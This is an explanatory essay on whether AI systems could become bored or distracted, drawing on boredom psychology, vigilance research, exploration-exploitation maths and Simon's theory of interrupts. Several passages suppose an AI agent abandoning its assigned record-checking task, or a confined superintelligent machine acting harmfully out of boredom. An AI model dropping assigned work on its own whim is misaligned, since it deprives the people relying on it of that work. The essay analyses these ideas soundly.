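# Would AI minds get bored or distracted? Human foibles and the motivation of machines

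## What are boredom and distractibility, and what would it mean for a machine to have them?

Boredom is a state that signals unsatisfying engagement with the current activity and pushes towards another. Distractibility is the tendency of irrelevant input to pull processing or action away from the current task. Humans have both, but it is much less clear whether an intelligent machine would, because nobody has settled how much of either comes from intelligence itself and how much from the particular animals psychologists have studied.

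Suppose a clerk and a simple program each have to check ten thousand near-identical records for wrong dates. The clerk starts well, but somewhere in the first thousand she looks at a line without reading it, and a conversation in the corridor distracts her from a few more. By the afternoon she is thinking about dinner and would take almost any other job in the building. The program applies the same rule to every record, so it misses the errors the rule doesn't cover as often at the start as at the end. Systems that learn, especially from human writing, may behave differently. To judge whether they get bored or distracted, we need some idea of what boredom and distraction are in the clerk.

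### Four accounts of human boredom

Psychologists disagree about this. Danckert and Elpidorou (2023), in *In search of boredom*, review three leading explanations and then offer their own.

One explanation is that boredom makes people seek a different feeling, even an unpleasant one. According to *On the Function of Boredom*, working towards a goal stirs up emotion, and boredom sets in as that emotion fades, because another goal could now be more rewarding. Shane Bench and Heather Lench tested the idea in three experiments, which Dolan (2025) describes in *Boredom drives people to seek new experiences*. They repeatedly showed 55 students the same neutral pictures, then let them choose between more neutral pictures and unpleasant ones, such as cockroaches and dirty dishes. More than half chose the unpleasant pictures, and the more bored students were, the more likely they were to do so. In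 a later experiment with 145 people, those bored by pleasant pictures often switched to unpleasant ones, and those bored by unpleasant pictures tended to switch to pleasant ones. Each result rests on a single choice in a laboratory, and Bench and Lench did not check whether switching made anyone less bored.

Danckert and Elpidorou object that an experience can have novelty or meaning without the other. Speech in an unfamiliar language is full of novelty but can mean nothing to the listener, while a regular family meal can matter a good deal without holding any surprises. People absorbed in a familiar skill are not bored.

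Another account, which borrows from economics, holds that boredom is the feeling of a rising opportunity cost. The opportunity cost of an activity is the value of whatever one gives up by doing it. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers left people alone in an empty room with their thoughts. Some participants gave themselves electric shocks that they had earlier said they would pay to avoid. In follow-up experiments, bored participants shocked themselves more often than sad ones.

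Struk, Scholer and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Rich environments, dull experiences* (2020). They asked 228 undergraduates to sit for fifteen minutes and entertain themselves by thinking. Some sat in a bare office. Others sat in a similar office with an open laptop, a half-built Lego car, an unfinished jigsaw, and paper and crayons, none of which they were allowed to touch. A hidden camera recorded who broke the rules, and the main comparison excluded them, leaving 91 people in each group. On a scale from 1 to 9, mean boredom was 4.47 in the room with the forbidden activities and 3.62 in the bare one. The gap was modest, about two fifths of a standard deviation, and neither group was very bored. The researchers had also expected people in the richer room to want more strongly to do something. Their mean rating was higher (5.01 against 4.43), but the difference was not statistically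 significant. Danckert and Elpidorou's review nevertheless reports the desire to engage as higher in that room.

So seeing better options can make an activity more boring. Opportunity cost may not be the reason, though, because the Lego may simply have raised people's expectations of the 15 minutes, as Danckert and Elpidorou suggest. They also point out that effort and fatigue go with rising opportunity costs too, so something else must distinguish boredom from them.

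Attentional theorists attribute boredom to a mismatch between the attention a task demands and the attention a person gives it. Plenty of evidence links boredom and attention. Tasks that strain attention bore people, and people with poor attentional control report more boredom. It is less certain which causes which. Hunter and Eastwood (2018) had people rate their boredom at intervals during a long attention task. As Danckert and Elpidorou summarise the results, after the first stretch of the task, lapses of attention were associated with later boredom, and from then on boredom was also associated with later lapses. Each seems to feed the other, though correlations of this kind can't prove it. Attention can't fully explain boredom, however, because military drone operators keep their eyes on the screen and still find the work boring.

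Danckert and Elpidorou themselves propose that people try to keep their mental engagement within a preferred range, a "Goldilocks zone", and that boredom signals a departure from it. The mechanism compares a desired level of engagement with a running measure of the actual level. On this account, lost novelty, better alternatives, wandering attention and lack of meaning are all ways of leaving the range. This leads to the unusual prediction that people should be bored above the range as well as below it. *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point* (Trudel, Risko and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments that fit this prediction. In one, boredom on a simulated air-traffic task peaked when the task was very easy and when it was very hard. In the other, people either won or lost every round of rock, paper, scissors against a computer, and those who felt very much or very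 little in control were the most bored.

Trudel and colleagues concede that these experiments measure engagement only indirectly. Their paper, which Danckert and Elpidorou co-wrote, is also a theoretical restatement, so it hardly counts as independent support. A more serious problem is that the preferred range varies with the person, the goal and the setting. Until somebody can measure it separately from the boredom it is supposed to explain, the account will fit almost any result. The account is still useful for thinking about machines because it lists parts one could look for.

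### The long watch and the interruption

Some of the records that the clerk misses are due to the vigilance decrement rather than boredom. This is the fall in people's detection performance as a monotonous watch goes on. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) traces its study to 1943, when the British Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, in which observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump. Their detections dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour watch. According to the historical review *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive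 had no effect.

One explanation is that watching is hard and uses up a limited resource. Another is that watching is dull, so the mind withdraws and wanders. Hemmerich and colleagues find experiments that support each, since performance can decline both when the task is very demanding and when it demands almost nothing.

Researchers cannot even agree on what declines. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment, supposes that each moment gives the observer some amount of evidence, which varies around one average when there is no signal and around a higher average when there is. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between those averages divided by the standard deviation:

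d′ = (mean with signal − mean without signal) / standard deviation

The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the observer decides to report a signal. Detections can fall because sensitivity (d′) falls, because the criterion rises, or because the person has stopped looking for a while. In 1963 two teams applied signal detection theory to long watches. Broadbent and Gregory attributed the drop in detections to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Researchers have disagreed ever since, partly because observers in many of these tasks raise so few false alarms that a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity.

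People may begin a watch by overestimating how often signals will come, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Craig, who analysed thirty published studies in 1978, thought this adjustment accounted for much of the rise in the criterion, which is how much evidence people require before they report a signal. If he was right, a learner that could not tire might show a similar decline in reports. A falling hit rate is therefore weak evidence of anything like weariness, in a person or in a machine.

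The decline isn't universal either. Hemmerich and colleagues mention work on reading mammograms, a high-stakes task, in which sensitivity did not fall with time. Jumping spiders show a decline within about twelve minutes, but dolphins kept detecting target tones for 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with half the brain at a time. How much performance fades over a long watch seems to depend a good deal on how the watcher's nervous system rests and on what the watcher stands to lose.

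Distraction can happen at any point in a task. The clerk may miss more records as time passes in a silent office, but the conversation in the corridor can make her miss one in the first minute, when she is fresh and even interested. Hemmerich and colleagues note that an urgent or emotionally charged stimulus can override what a person currently intends to do, which is useful when the stimulus is a danger. Boredom makes a person easier to interrupt, but the traits can occur separately. A machine might grow less accurate over a long input without any tendency to switch to other work, or it might follow every stray remark in a document and never abandon a dull task.

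### Bored by what one judges best

The clerk may be bored all afternoon even though she believes that checking the records is the best thing she could be doing. Yao (2015) argues in *Boredom and the Divided Mind* that this is common, and that the reverse is too. Someone who needs sleep before an important meeting stays up watching an inane television programme, though she thinks neither that the programme is any good nor that watching it is good for her.

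The philosopher Harry Frankfurt took boredom as a sign that we don't find the thing boring us important. Yao replies that boredom responds to features such as sameness, which can spoil a thing without lowering our opinion of it. We can tire of a song after hearing it too often and still think it's excellent. A defender of Frankfurt could answer that the listener still praises the song but no longer really values it. That answer is harder to defend for tax forms and queues, because people who are bored the whole time still insist that these things must be done, and do them.

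If Yao is right, giving a machine the correct ranking of its tasks does not settle whether it will stay with the top one. That depends on how the ranking connects to action. In the simple record-checker, the ranking directly determines what the machine does, so boredom cannot arise.

### What would count as a bored machine?

Much of the recent evidence about machines concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. In pretraining, a developer trains the network on an enormous amount of mostly human writing, including writing about tedious jobs. Post-training then shapes how it behaves, usually to make it a helpful assistant. A model can use only a limited stretch of text at once, called its context window, and earlier text that no longer fits has no influence on the next word. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser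 or a file editor, so it can take many actions in a row and could do the clerk's job.

After four thousand records, such an agent might write that it has had enough of dates and start tidying the folder. Three claims about it are easy to confuse.

The weakest claim is that the machine behaves as if bored. Logs of its actions can show whether it switches tasks, stops early, cuts corners or complains, and whether it does so more as the work repeats. A fair test also gives the same agent equally long but varied material, because the behavior might otherwise come from the length of the text or from an instruction that has dropped out of the context window. Even a clear result wouldn't establish the cause, since a programmer can write a script that just prints a complaint at record 4,000.

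A stronger claim is that the machine has a state that plays the same functional role as boredom. Philosophers call a state functional if it is defined by its causes and effects, whether or not anyone feels anything, and Elpidorou, in *Boredom as Cognitive Allostasis*, holds that human boredom is a state of this kind. Because their account does not depend on any particular neurophysiology, Danckert and Elpidorou think it can extend to animals and even to machines. Evidence for this claim has to come from inside the system. Researchers would look for an internal quantity that rises when engagement falls short of an expected level and that predicts a switch to something else. They would then raise that quantity while keeping the task the same to see whether the machine leaves sooner, and lower it to see whether the machine stays. A machine could pass this test without ever complaining. Engineers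 can also build such a state on purpose, as they do in work on artificial curiosity when they reward a learner for finding what it cannot yet predict.

The strongest claim, that the machine feels bored, has the poorest evidence. Researchers mostly measure boredom in people by asking them, typically with a scale like Struk and colleagues' 1-to-9 one, and it is reasonable to trust the answers because the people answering are built much like the people asking. Bodily measurements don't provide an independent check. Danckert and Elpidorou describe an experiment that used changes in heart rate to prompt questions about mood, and it found no definitive signature for boredom or any other distinct feeling. A language model's report is weaker evidence than a person's, because pretraining on human text is enough to make it produce the sentence "I'm bored" whether or not it feels anything. Finding a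 state in the machine that functions as boredom does would help only someone who already thinks that feelings are defined by their function. Someone who thinks feeling depends on a living body could accept every measurement and still deny that the machine feels bored.

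## Must an intelligent machine be capable of boredom?

Some people have expected intelligent machines to get bored even if nobody designed them to, because they think boredom comes with intelligence. The best-known example is a forecast about chess by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that any program able to beat anyone at chess would not be one that only played chess, but would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as a person. If someone proposed a game, it might answer, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

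### What the chess machines settled

Hofstadter based this view on how chess is played. In the mid-1970s the best chess programs played like good amateurs, by searching through huge numbers of possible continuations. Human experts rely more on recognising familiar kinds of position, which call for familiar kinds of plan. Hofstadter's friend Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, argued that no program would match the best players without this general ability to see patterns and grasp abstract concepts. A program with this ability could presumably think about many things besides chess, and might prefer them to chess.

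Search turned out to be enough to win at chess once computers were fast. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, had already called Hofstadter's forecast wrong after an earlier match, which Kasparov won. Davis pointed out that Deep Blue couldn't talk about poetry or even about chess. It couldn't answer what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It could only produce extraordinarily good moves. Hofstadter eventually agreed. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who worked with him, recounts that in 2014 he told a room of Google researchers that he had been "dead wrong".

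Deep Blue played superb chess without general intelligence. Its example therefore leaves open whether a machine with general intelligence would have moods.

Davis thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper point, that it is valuable to be able to step outside a problem and look at it from above. He thought Kasparov won that earlier match because this ability let him work out where Deep Blue was weak. A reasoner with the same ability can notice that it is playing its ten-thousandth game of chess, but it need not be bored by that. An accountant, for example, may be glad that this year's form has the same boxes as last year's.

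In 2012 the writer Nicholas Carr, quoted in The Dish's *Artificial Boredom*, jokingly suggested replacing the Turing test with a test of boredom. The tester would give a computer the job of spotting house numbers in video images and check on it a couple of hours later. If it was looking at Facebook, artificial intelligence would have arrived. But a computer might abandon the job because it is broken, and finishing the job wouldn't show how intelligent it is.

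### Elpidorou's argument

Andreas Elpidorou, the philosopher who holds that boredom is a functional state, offers a proper argument. He set it out in 2020 in an essay for Scientific American, *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*

He defines boredom by its function. A machine is bored if it has a state that alerts it when a situation is less engaging than it expects and pushes it to do something else.

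Elpidorou then argues that machines will need such a state. Without it, an autonomous learner might find one stimulus endlessly entertaining, learn the same fact over and over, or sit idle with no plan for change. In his *Boredom FAQ*, he adds that the state could guide an AI from one task to another and protect it against "engagement loops". Some engineers at least agree that it is useful. *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018) reports that agents with a form of boredom consistently did better than other curious agents at learning a model of their world.

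Elpidorou concludes that smarter and more autonomous machines will probably experience boredom, and worries about what it would lead them to do. People have blamed boredom for forest fires, sadism, the theft of a tank and mass murder. He thinks an advanced AI could be worse off than we are, because its demand for engagement would grow quickly while its opportunities might not. Researchers who confined a superintelligent machine for safety would also have to keep it from getting bored.

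He doesn't claim any of this is inevitable. The Scientific American essay calls it foolish to assert that future machines must experience boredom. *Philosophy of the blasé* (2025), an article from his university, attributes to him only the view that certain autonomous systems could experience it.

One can accept Elpidorou's definition of boredom and still doubt that learners need it. They do need some protection against getting stuck, but many things can provide that. A web crawler, the program that gathers pages for a search engine, can avoid fetching the same pages repeatedly by keeping a list of the addresses it has visited. It has no expected level of engagement, no signal that a page has fallen short of that level, and no general push towards other activities. Elpidorou might reply that such tricks stop working once a machine has to find its own tasks in an open world. That may be true,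 but he doesn't argue for it in the essay. The 2018 result doesn't settle the matter either, because it shows that boredom gave one kind of learner an advantage, not that learners need boredom.

The harms of boredom depend on even more features of the human version. In *Boredom and Cognitive Engagement*, Elpidorou describes the desire in boredom as "thin", because it amounts to the command "Do something else!" with no indication of what. He uses this to explain why boredom leads some people to good deeds and others to terrible ones. An engineer who wanted the benefits could build a much more specific signal, such as one that moves the machine to the next item on a list of approved tasks. That machine would have the alarm and the push, so by Elpidorou's definition it might well be bored, but it would have no more reason to do harm than it had before.

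The worry about confinement has a similar gap, because it assumes that a machine's expected level of engagement will rise with its intelligence. Nothing in Elpidorou and Danckert's account ties that level to intelligence, and someone may be able to choose it for a machine.

### Bogdan's stronger thesis

Martin Bogdan, a computer scientist at Leipzig University, proposes in *Is Boredom an Indicator on the way to Singularity of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) that only systems that can be bored are intelligent. He took up the subject after two colleagues asked him whether machine learning can get bored, and his quick answer was no.

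He starts from the psychological idea that boredom signals an uninteresting state and prompts a move to a satisfying one. He reasons that a system needs intelligence to recognise that it is bored and, more importantly, to escape its boredom, and concludes that boredom is an essential part of intelligence.

Bogdan's reasoning supports the claim that only intelligent systems can be bored, but it doesn't follow that an intelligent system must be capable of boredom. People also need intelligence to cheat at cards, yet an honest player can be intelligent. In his conclusion, Bogdan states the thesis in the form his reasoning supports, without mentioning the change.

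Bogdan then asks which learning machines could be bored. He rules out systems that learn by standard methods such as backpropagation, which adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors, because these systems follow the learning rule whether or not the task interests them. He thinks reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, might allow boredom under some conditions. His best candidates are spiking neural networks, which imitate the timed pulses of real neurons, if they also learn as brains do. Such a network would organise itself much as a brain does, so it could get bored as brains do.

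This is a reason to expect boredom in a close enough copy of a human brain, but not in other kinds of intelligence. Bogdan's formal hypothesis covers only "human-like" intelligence. That makes it easier to defend but close to true by definition, since a mind that never got bored would be unlike ours in that respect. His classification also has the odd consequence that language models, because they are trained with backpropagation, could not have human-like intelligence, however well they reasoned or wrote. Bogdan admits that his view is debatable and depends on how one defines boredom and intelligence.

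### Exploring without getting bored

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, answered this line of thought in 2009, before Elpidorou and Bogdan published their versions of it. He accepted that every agent has to divide its efforts between exploration (trying options to learn their value) and exploitation (using the best option known so far). But he warned against concluding that any rational agent will therefore sometimes get bored with exploiting. Boredom is one way to make an agent explore, and an ideal agent could use others.

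According to Yudkowsky, people want a steady trickle of novelty as a terminal value, meaning for its own sake. For an ideal agent, novelty would have only instrumental value, as a means to something else. Evolution may have given us boredom because it led our ancestors to explore. We still want novelty even where exploring gains us nothing, much as people who use birth control still enjoy sex.

He imagined a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it would put a lot of resources into finding better ways to gather material and make paperclips. As improvements became harder to find, it would search less and manufacture more. Eventually it would repeat the best method it had found, with no reason to want a change.

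Yudkowsky also saw that whether an activity counts as repetitive depends on how it is described. Breathing repeats the same few movements for a lifetime, and hardly anyone tires of it. People don't tire of learning from experience either, though described abstractly enough, that is also the same thing every time. Boredom applies mostly to activities between these two levels, such as playing one level of a video game. He imagined a conscious Deep Blue that feels it never plays the same game twice, until it watches its own program and finds the same routines running for every move. The facts about chess don't settle whether this machine is repeating itself. It would need a standard of sameness before it could be bored, and a standard unlike ours would make it bored by different things.

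Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a shorter version of the reply in *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The objection is that an AI trying to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible would eventually tire of cubes. They answer that an AI would by default have its own strange mixture of motives and no boredom, and that any boredom it did have would have different triggers from a human's. Someone who calls the cubes boring is judging them as a way of having fun, and the AI isn't trying to have fun. The reply applies the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence.

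They also say it is "vanishingly unlikely" that AI will care about fun, which is a stronger claim than their argument supports. Even if intelligence doesn't require human boredom, a machine might acquire it another way, perhaps from the people or the writing it learns from.

Yudkowsky's fear is nearly the reverse of Elpidorou's. He counts boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, among the human qualities without which the future would lose most of its value, because beings that never got bored might be content to play the best level of the best game forever.

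### A worked example

A small problem helps show the difference between exploring and getting bored. An agent pulls one of two levers in each of N rounds. It knows that the left lever gives a reward of 0.6 every time. It has never tried the right lever. There is a 0.3 chance that the right lever gives a reward of 1 every time, and otherwise it always gives 0.

If there is only one round, the agent should pull left, because the right lever is worth only 0.3 on average. With more rounds, a single pull of the right lever is more useful, because it shows what that lever will pay from then on. Suppose the agent tries it once at the start and afterwards uses whichever lever is better. On average it gets:

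- 0.3 in the opening round
- 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 in each later round

Over N rounds that comes to

0.3 + 0.72(N − 1) = 0.72N − 0.42

An agent that never tries the right lever gets 0.6N over N rounds. An agent that tries it gives up 0.3 in the first round and gains an average of 0.12 in every later round, so the trial comes out ahead if there are at least four rounds. The totals with and without the trial are 1.74 and 1.80 over three rounds, 2.46 and 2.40 over four, and 71.58 and 60 over a hundred.

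After that single pull, the ideal agent has nothing left to learn, so it pulls the better lever in the second round and every round after. Most people would be sick of it long before the thousandth round, but the agent has the same reason to pull the lever then as it had in the second.

The real world is rarely so fixed, and boredom might be useful when things change. Suppose the right lever now has a 1 per cent chance of resetting in each round. Each reset sets its payoff to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 otherwise, and that payoff lasts until the next reset. The left lever still pays 0.6, and the agent knows all these odds.

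Suppose the agent has just pulled the right lever and got nothing. The chance that this lever will be paying 1 after k more rounds is

p(k) = 0.3 × (1 − 0.99^k)

The chance that a check succeeds is only 0.3 per cent in the next round, so trying again at once would be silly. But the chance reaches about 3 per cent after ten rounds and 9 per cent after thirty-four, and keeps rising towards 30 per cent. If a check fails, the agent loses the 0.6 that the left lever would have given. If it succeeds, the agent gains an extra 0.4 a round for as long as the lever stays good, which is about 143 rounds on average. The total gain is about 57, less the 0.6 that the agent loses when the lever goes bad. This is so much larger than the loss from a failed check that the agent should keep looking.

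To get the highest average over a very long run, the agent should check about every 34 rounds, which raises its average from 0.60 to about 0.69 a round. If the resets come ten times less often, the best interval grows to about a hundred rounds. If they never come, the agent should never check again.

Only the payoffs and the odds of a reset determine when this agent tries the right lever. Repetition makes no difference to it, although someone who watched it pull left thirty-three times and then switch might think it had become restless. Once the right lever starts paying 1, the agent pulls it every round and never goes back to check the left one, which can't pay more than 0.6. If it learned that the reset mechanism had broken, it would stop checking immediately, whereas a bored person who knows there is nothing on television may go on changing channels.

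### When the best policy is out of reach

Choosing between two levers with known odds is easy. In most situations, though, to calculate the exact value of trying something, an agent would have to consider everything it might discover and how each discovery would change its later choices. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* that this calculation is usually intractable, and they think boredom is how the human brain keeps track of that value.

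In their theory, the full value of an action is

full value = expected reward + value of information

where the value of information is how much the agent can expect to gain later from what the action teaches it. Boredom signals the value of exploring. It should be strong when the present task has little left to teach and there may be something better elsewhere.

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with two levers. One always pays 1. The other starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 each round with equal probability. An agent that keeps pulling the steady lever always expects the other to pay 0 on average, but it grows less certain of the payoff. After 100 rounds the payoff's standard deviation is 10, so the lever could easily be paying 8 or −8. The agent can stay if the payoff is good and leave if it is bad, so trying the lever eventually becomes worthwhile, even though that one pull still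 has a lower expected payoff than the steady lever.

The theory treats mental fatigue separately. A person can improve later decisions by looking for new information, or by stopping to think through the information they already have. The brain seems to do some of this thinking by replaying past experiences. Agrawal and colleagues assume that it can't replay and act at the same time, and they propose that fatigue signals the value of pausing to replay. A hard new task should therefore be tiring, because there is plenty to work out, and a task the person has mastered should be boring. Both feelings reflect the value of what the person could be doing instead. A computer that had to choose between acting and planning would face the same trade-off, but adding a second processor might let it do both at once.

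Some of the evidence comes from experiments by Geana and colleagues, in which people predicted the next number in a series. In one version the numbers clustered around a fixed average, so there was something to learn. In another they were spread evenly at random between 0 and 100. In a third, participants saw each number before they had to predict it. Boredom tended to be lower when people were still learning. When they could switch between versions, they spent the most time on the clustered one, although they would have earned more in the version that showed them the numbers in advance.

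Agrawal and colleagues take this as a sign that boredom follows the value of information. But it's hard to see how anyone could use the average of a meaningless series of numbers. The result fits Yudkowsky's view at least as well, since people seem to have valued learning that would never benefit them.

Another experiment by Geana's team also suggests that human boredom is a poor guide to when exploring is worthwhile. Participants played a two-lever game, knowing which task would come next. Those who expected a more interesting task found the game more boring, and more bored participants explored more within it. Yet they couldn't leave the game early, so the later task should have made no difference to how they played. Similarly, people in Struk and colleagues' experiment were more bored in a room with a Lego car they weren't allowed to touch.

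Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict a result from Milyavskaya and colleagues, who found that a boring task raised people's ratings of fatigue more than an effortful one did. They suspect that the rating scale partly explains this result, and they warn that what people report may not reliably reflect the signals in the brain.

Machines that can't compute the value of information use rules of thumb. One common rule, Upper Confidence Bound, adds a bonus to the average reward that each option has paid so far and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus for option i is

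bonus = √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where n is the number of rounds so far and nᵢ is how often the agent has chosen that option. The bonus falls when the agent chooses the option and slowly rises while it chooses others.

If an agent applies this rule to the two fixed levers, and the right one always pays 0, it pulls that lever about 11 times in the first hundred rounds, 27 times in the first thousand and 45 times in the first ten thousand. The ideal agent would try it once. The pulls become rarer but never stop, because the rule also has to work for levers that pay out at random, where one bad result proves very little. It can't take advantage of the fact that these levers never change.

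So a limited agent may well have something closer to boredom than an ideal agent has. While it repeats one activity, the pressure to try others builds, even if nothing has changed, and eventually the agent leaves the option that has brought the most reward. Agrawal and colleagues use another rule with a similar effect, in which the bonus for visiting a place grows with the time since the agent's last visit and then levels off.

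This still lacks some of what makes boredom troublesome in people. The bonus is attached to particular options and affects the agent only by changing which one it picks. An agent with only one lever will therefore pull it indefinitely, without suffering from the lack of alternatives or trying to escape. Elpidorou's warning about confined machines applies only if the machine has a drive that persists, and perhaps grows, when there is no permitted way to satisfy it. People do seem to have such a drive, but none of these exploration rules requires one.

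Elpidorou's argument is strongest for a limited machine that has to find its own tasks. Nobody can attach a bonus to an option that hasn't been listed, so the machine may need a more general signal that it has stopped learning and should look elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues mention the rate of learning as another possible guide to exploration, and a learner that moved on whenever that rate fell below what it expected would come close to obeying the command "Do something else!" A machine that is given its tasks has much less need of such a signal. For example, a machine checking ten thousand records for wrong dates can take the next record from the list.

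## Must an intelligent machine be distractible?

Suppose the machine that checks records must also answer urgent messages and shut down a server that overheats. It can't safely finish ten thousand records before it looks at anything else. Some researchers have concluded from cases like this that a capable mind must be interruptible, and a few have concluded that it will also have emotions.

### Simon's argument for interrupts

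Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and founder of artificial intelligence, gave the classic version of the argument in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He was responding to the psychologist Ulric Neisser's complaint that programs meant to simulate human thought had no emotions and pursued one aim at a time. Simon agreed that this was true of existing programs but thought he could show how to add emotions and multiple aims.

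He assumes that the human nervous system is serial, meaning that it does only a few things at a time. He estimates that its activity during a tenth of a second affects only about seven familiar items, such as digits or short words. He also assumes that goals form a hierarchy. For example, to reach the 1400 block of a street, a person repeatedly walks a block and crosses an intersection, and each block is walked by stepping with the left foot and then the right. A program organised like this is single-minded, because every step serves the top goal.

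Even so, the program can serve several goals by putting them in a queue, just as someone who gets hungry while writing a letter can finish it and then eat. The program also needs rules for ending a task. It might stop when it succeeds, when the result is good enough, when a set time has run out, or when it has tried all its methods and failed. Simon calls the last two rules "impatience" and "discouragement", but neither requires any feeling.

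A queue works if the goals together take up a small part of the available time and each one arises well before it becomes critical. Hunger usually gives hours of warning, but a flying stone doesn't. Simon argues that to survive such events, a system needs a process that watches for them almost continuously, either alongside the main work or in rapid alternation with it. This process must be able to interrupt the main work, which the system can resume later or abandon.

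Simon thinks this mechanism explains much of what people call emotion. A sudden loud noise, for example, replaces a person's current goals with new ones. It also arouses the body, and he assumes this arousal produces the feeling. If he is right, a machine without a body could have the interrupts but not the feelings, though Simon was writing about people and doesn't draw that conclusion.

The argument applies even to a machine with only one goal. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker, for example, would still need to know at once if its factory caught fire. A machine needs interrupts if something important can happen before it finishes its current step. Otherwise it doesn't need them, however intelligent it is.

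Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, extended this line of thought to machines. They describe emotions as the product of interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. For example, seeing or imagining that one of its motives has been violated can disturb what an agent is doing for the sake of another. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) group this account with Simon's as theories that treat emotions as disturbances that come with interruptions and conflicts among goals.

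Sloman (1990) summarised the argument in *Emotions*, a message to an online discussion group, and credited Simon with its key idea. An intelligent agent has limited resources and several sources of motivation that often change, and it lives in a complex and largely unpredictable world. It therefore needs mechanisms that are "incidentally" capable of generating emotional states.

This claim is weaker than the title of the 1981 paper. A road network that carries heavy traffic can jam, but the jams serve no purpose and good design can make them rare. If emotions are a by-product in the same way, some robots might hardly have them. Sloman also thinks that feeling an emotion requires additional self-monitoring, and that the full human range, including nausea and being startled, requires a body like ours or a simulation of one. But he thinks a more or less disembodied intelligence could be excited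 about a mathematical discovery and disappointed when it failed.

### Ninety-eight wasted checks

Suppose alerts arrive while the machine is checking its records. It takes 1 minute to check an alert. Two per cent of alerts are urgent, and missing an urgent one costs 100 minutes of repairs. The machine can't tell which alerts are urgent until it checks them. For each alert, the average costs are:

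- 1 minute if the machine checks it
- 0.02 × 100 = 2 minutes if the machine ignores it

Each check therefore takes 1 minute and saves 2 minutes on average, so the best policy is to check every alert. For every 100 alerts, the machine spends 100 minutes on checks and avoids an average of 200 minutes of repairs. About 98 of the checks find nothing. An onlooker who saw the machine drop its work 98 times for no visible benefit would probably call it distractible.

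In general, the machine should check whenever

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the alert is urgent, L is the loss from missing an urgent one and c is the cost of a check. With these numbers, it should check anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being urgent.

The time a check takes includes the time needed to get back to work. If a check takes a minute and a person needs another minute and a half to find her place, she loses 2.5 minutes each time and is better off ignoring the alerts. A machine that resumes instantly loses only the minute, so it should check them all. A machine that switches tasks better than people may therefore look more distractible than they do, because it loses less time to each interruption and can accept more of them.

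The machine doesn't always have to stop at once. If urgent alerts can wait an hour, it can read them in hourly batches, as with Simon's queue, and lose its place only once per batch. Interrupts are worth having only for alerts that can't wait until the next convenient pause.

### Interruption without distraction

A clerk who overhears a conversation in the corridor may miss a record, even if she knows the conversation has nothing to do with her. The machine's wasted checks are different, because it had to check each alert to determine whether the alert mattered.

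If only one alert in two hundred were urgent, a check would take a minute and save half a minute on average. A well-designed machine that knew this would stop checking, and one that kept checking would be distractible, because the alerts would be taking it away from its work for more time than they saved.

Simon distinguishes interruption from disruption. A trained soldier who hears aircraft approaching drops what he is doing and carries out an organised response. But if an intense stimulus persists, it can keep interrupting the response, so the person never deals with its cause. Similarly, a server flooded with network traffic can spend so much time handling new arrivals that it finishes almost nothing.

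As Simon argued, a machine facing urgent and unpredictable events has to be interruptible. It must also spend some processing on irrelevant input, since it can't dismiss an alert without examining it at least briefly. If it takes a quick look first to decide what to check properly, that look will sometimes be wrong. Simon notes that people are more likely to notice things that are intense and unexpected. These clues to danger are quick to detect, but they also make people jump when a door slams. A machine that relied on similar clues would have a similar weakness, and anyone who wanted its attention could get it by marking every message urgent.

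The argument doesn't show that a machine must keep being distracted by input it has already identified as irrelevant. A machine can be interruptible without being distractible. An ordinary laptop's processor, for example, stops many times a second to handle keystrokes, network traffic and timers, then resumes exactly where it left off.

Experience should also reduce the need for interrupts. Simon describes a novice cyclist who keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road. A skilled cyclist rarely has to, because the two activities have become one program, which Simon writes as "Carry on the conversation while keeping your balance." A machine that learned its surroundings well could likewise build precautions into its ordinary work, though it would still need interrupts for whatever it hadn't learned to predict.

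### What a second copy changes

Simon's premise of limited processing fits people better than it fits computers. The clerk can't split her attention, but a digital machine can run a copy of itself to check the alerts while the original works on the records. Out of a thousand alerts, about twenty will be urgent, so the original stops about twenty times instead of a thousand.

The checks still take a thousand minutes, but now they use another processor's time. If alerts arrive faster than one a minute, the copy falls behind and the machine needs another. An office gets a similar benefit when it hires somebody to answer the phone.

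A simple filter would use less computing power than a full copy. Suppose it uses almost none, catches 90 per cent of urgent alerts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. Out of a thousand alerts, it flags 18 of the 20 urgent ones and 98 of the other 980. The original spends 116 minutes checking these and loses 200 minutes to the two urgent alerts that the filter missed. The total is 316 minutes, compared with 1,000 if the original checked everything itself. But about 84 per cent of its interruptions are still false alarms.

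If the filter required stronger evidence before flagging anything, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the urgent alerts. Like the observers in vigilance experiments, it needs a criterion for how much evidence is enough, and extra processors don't remove the need to choose one.

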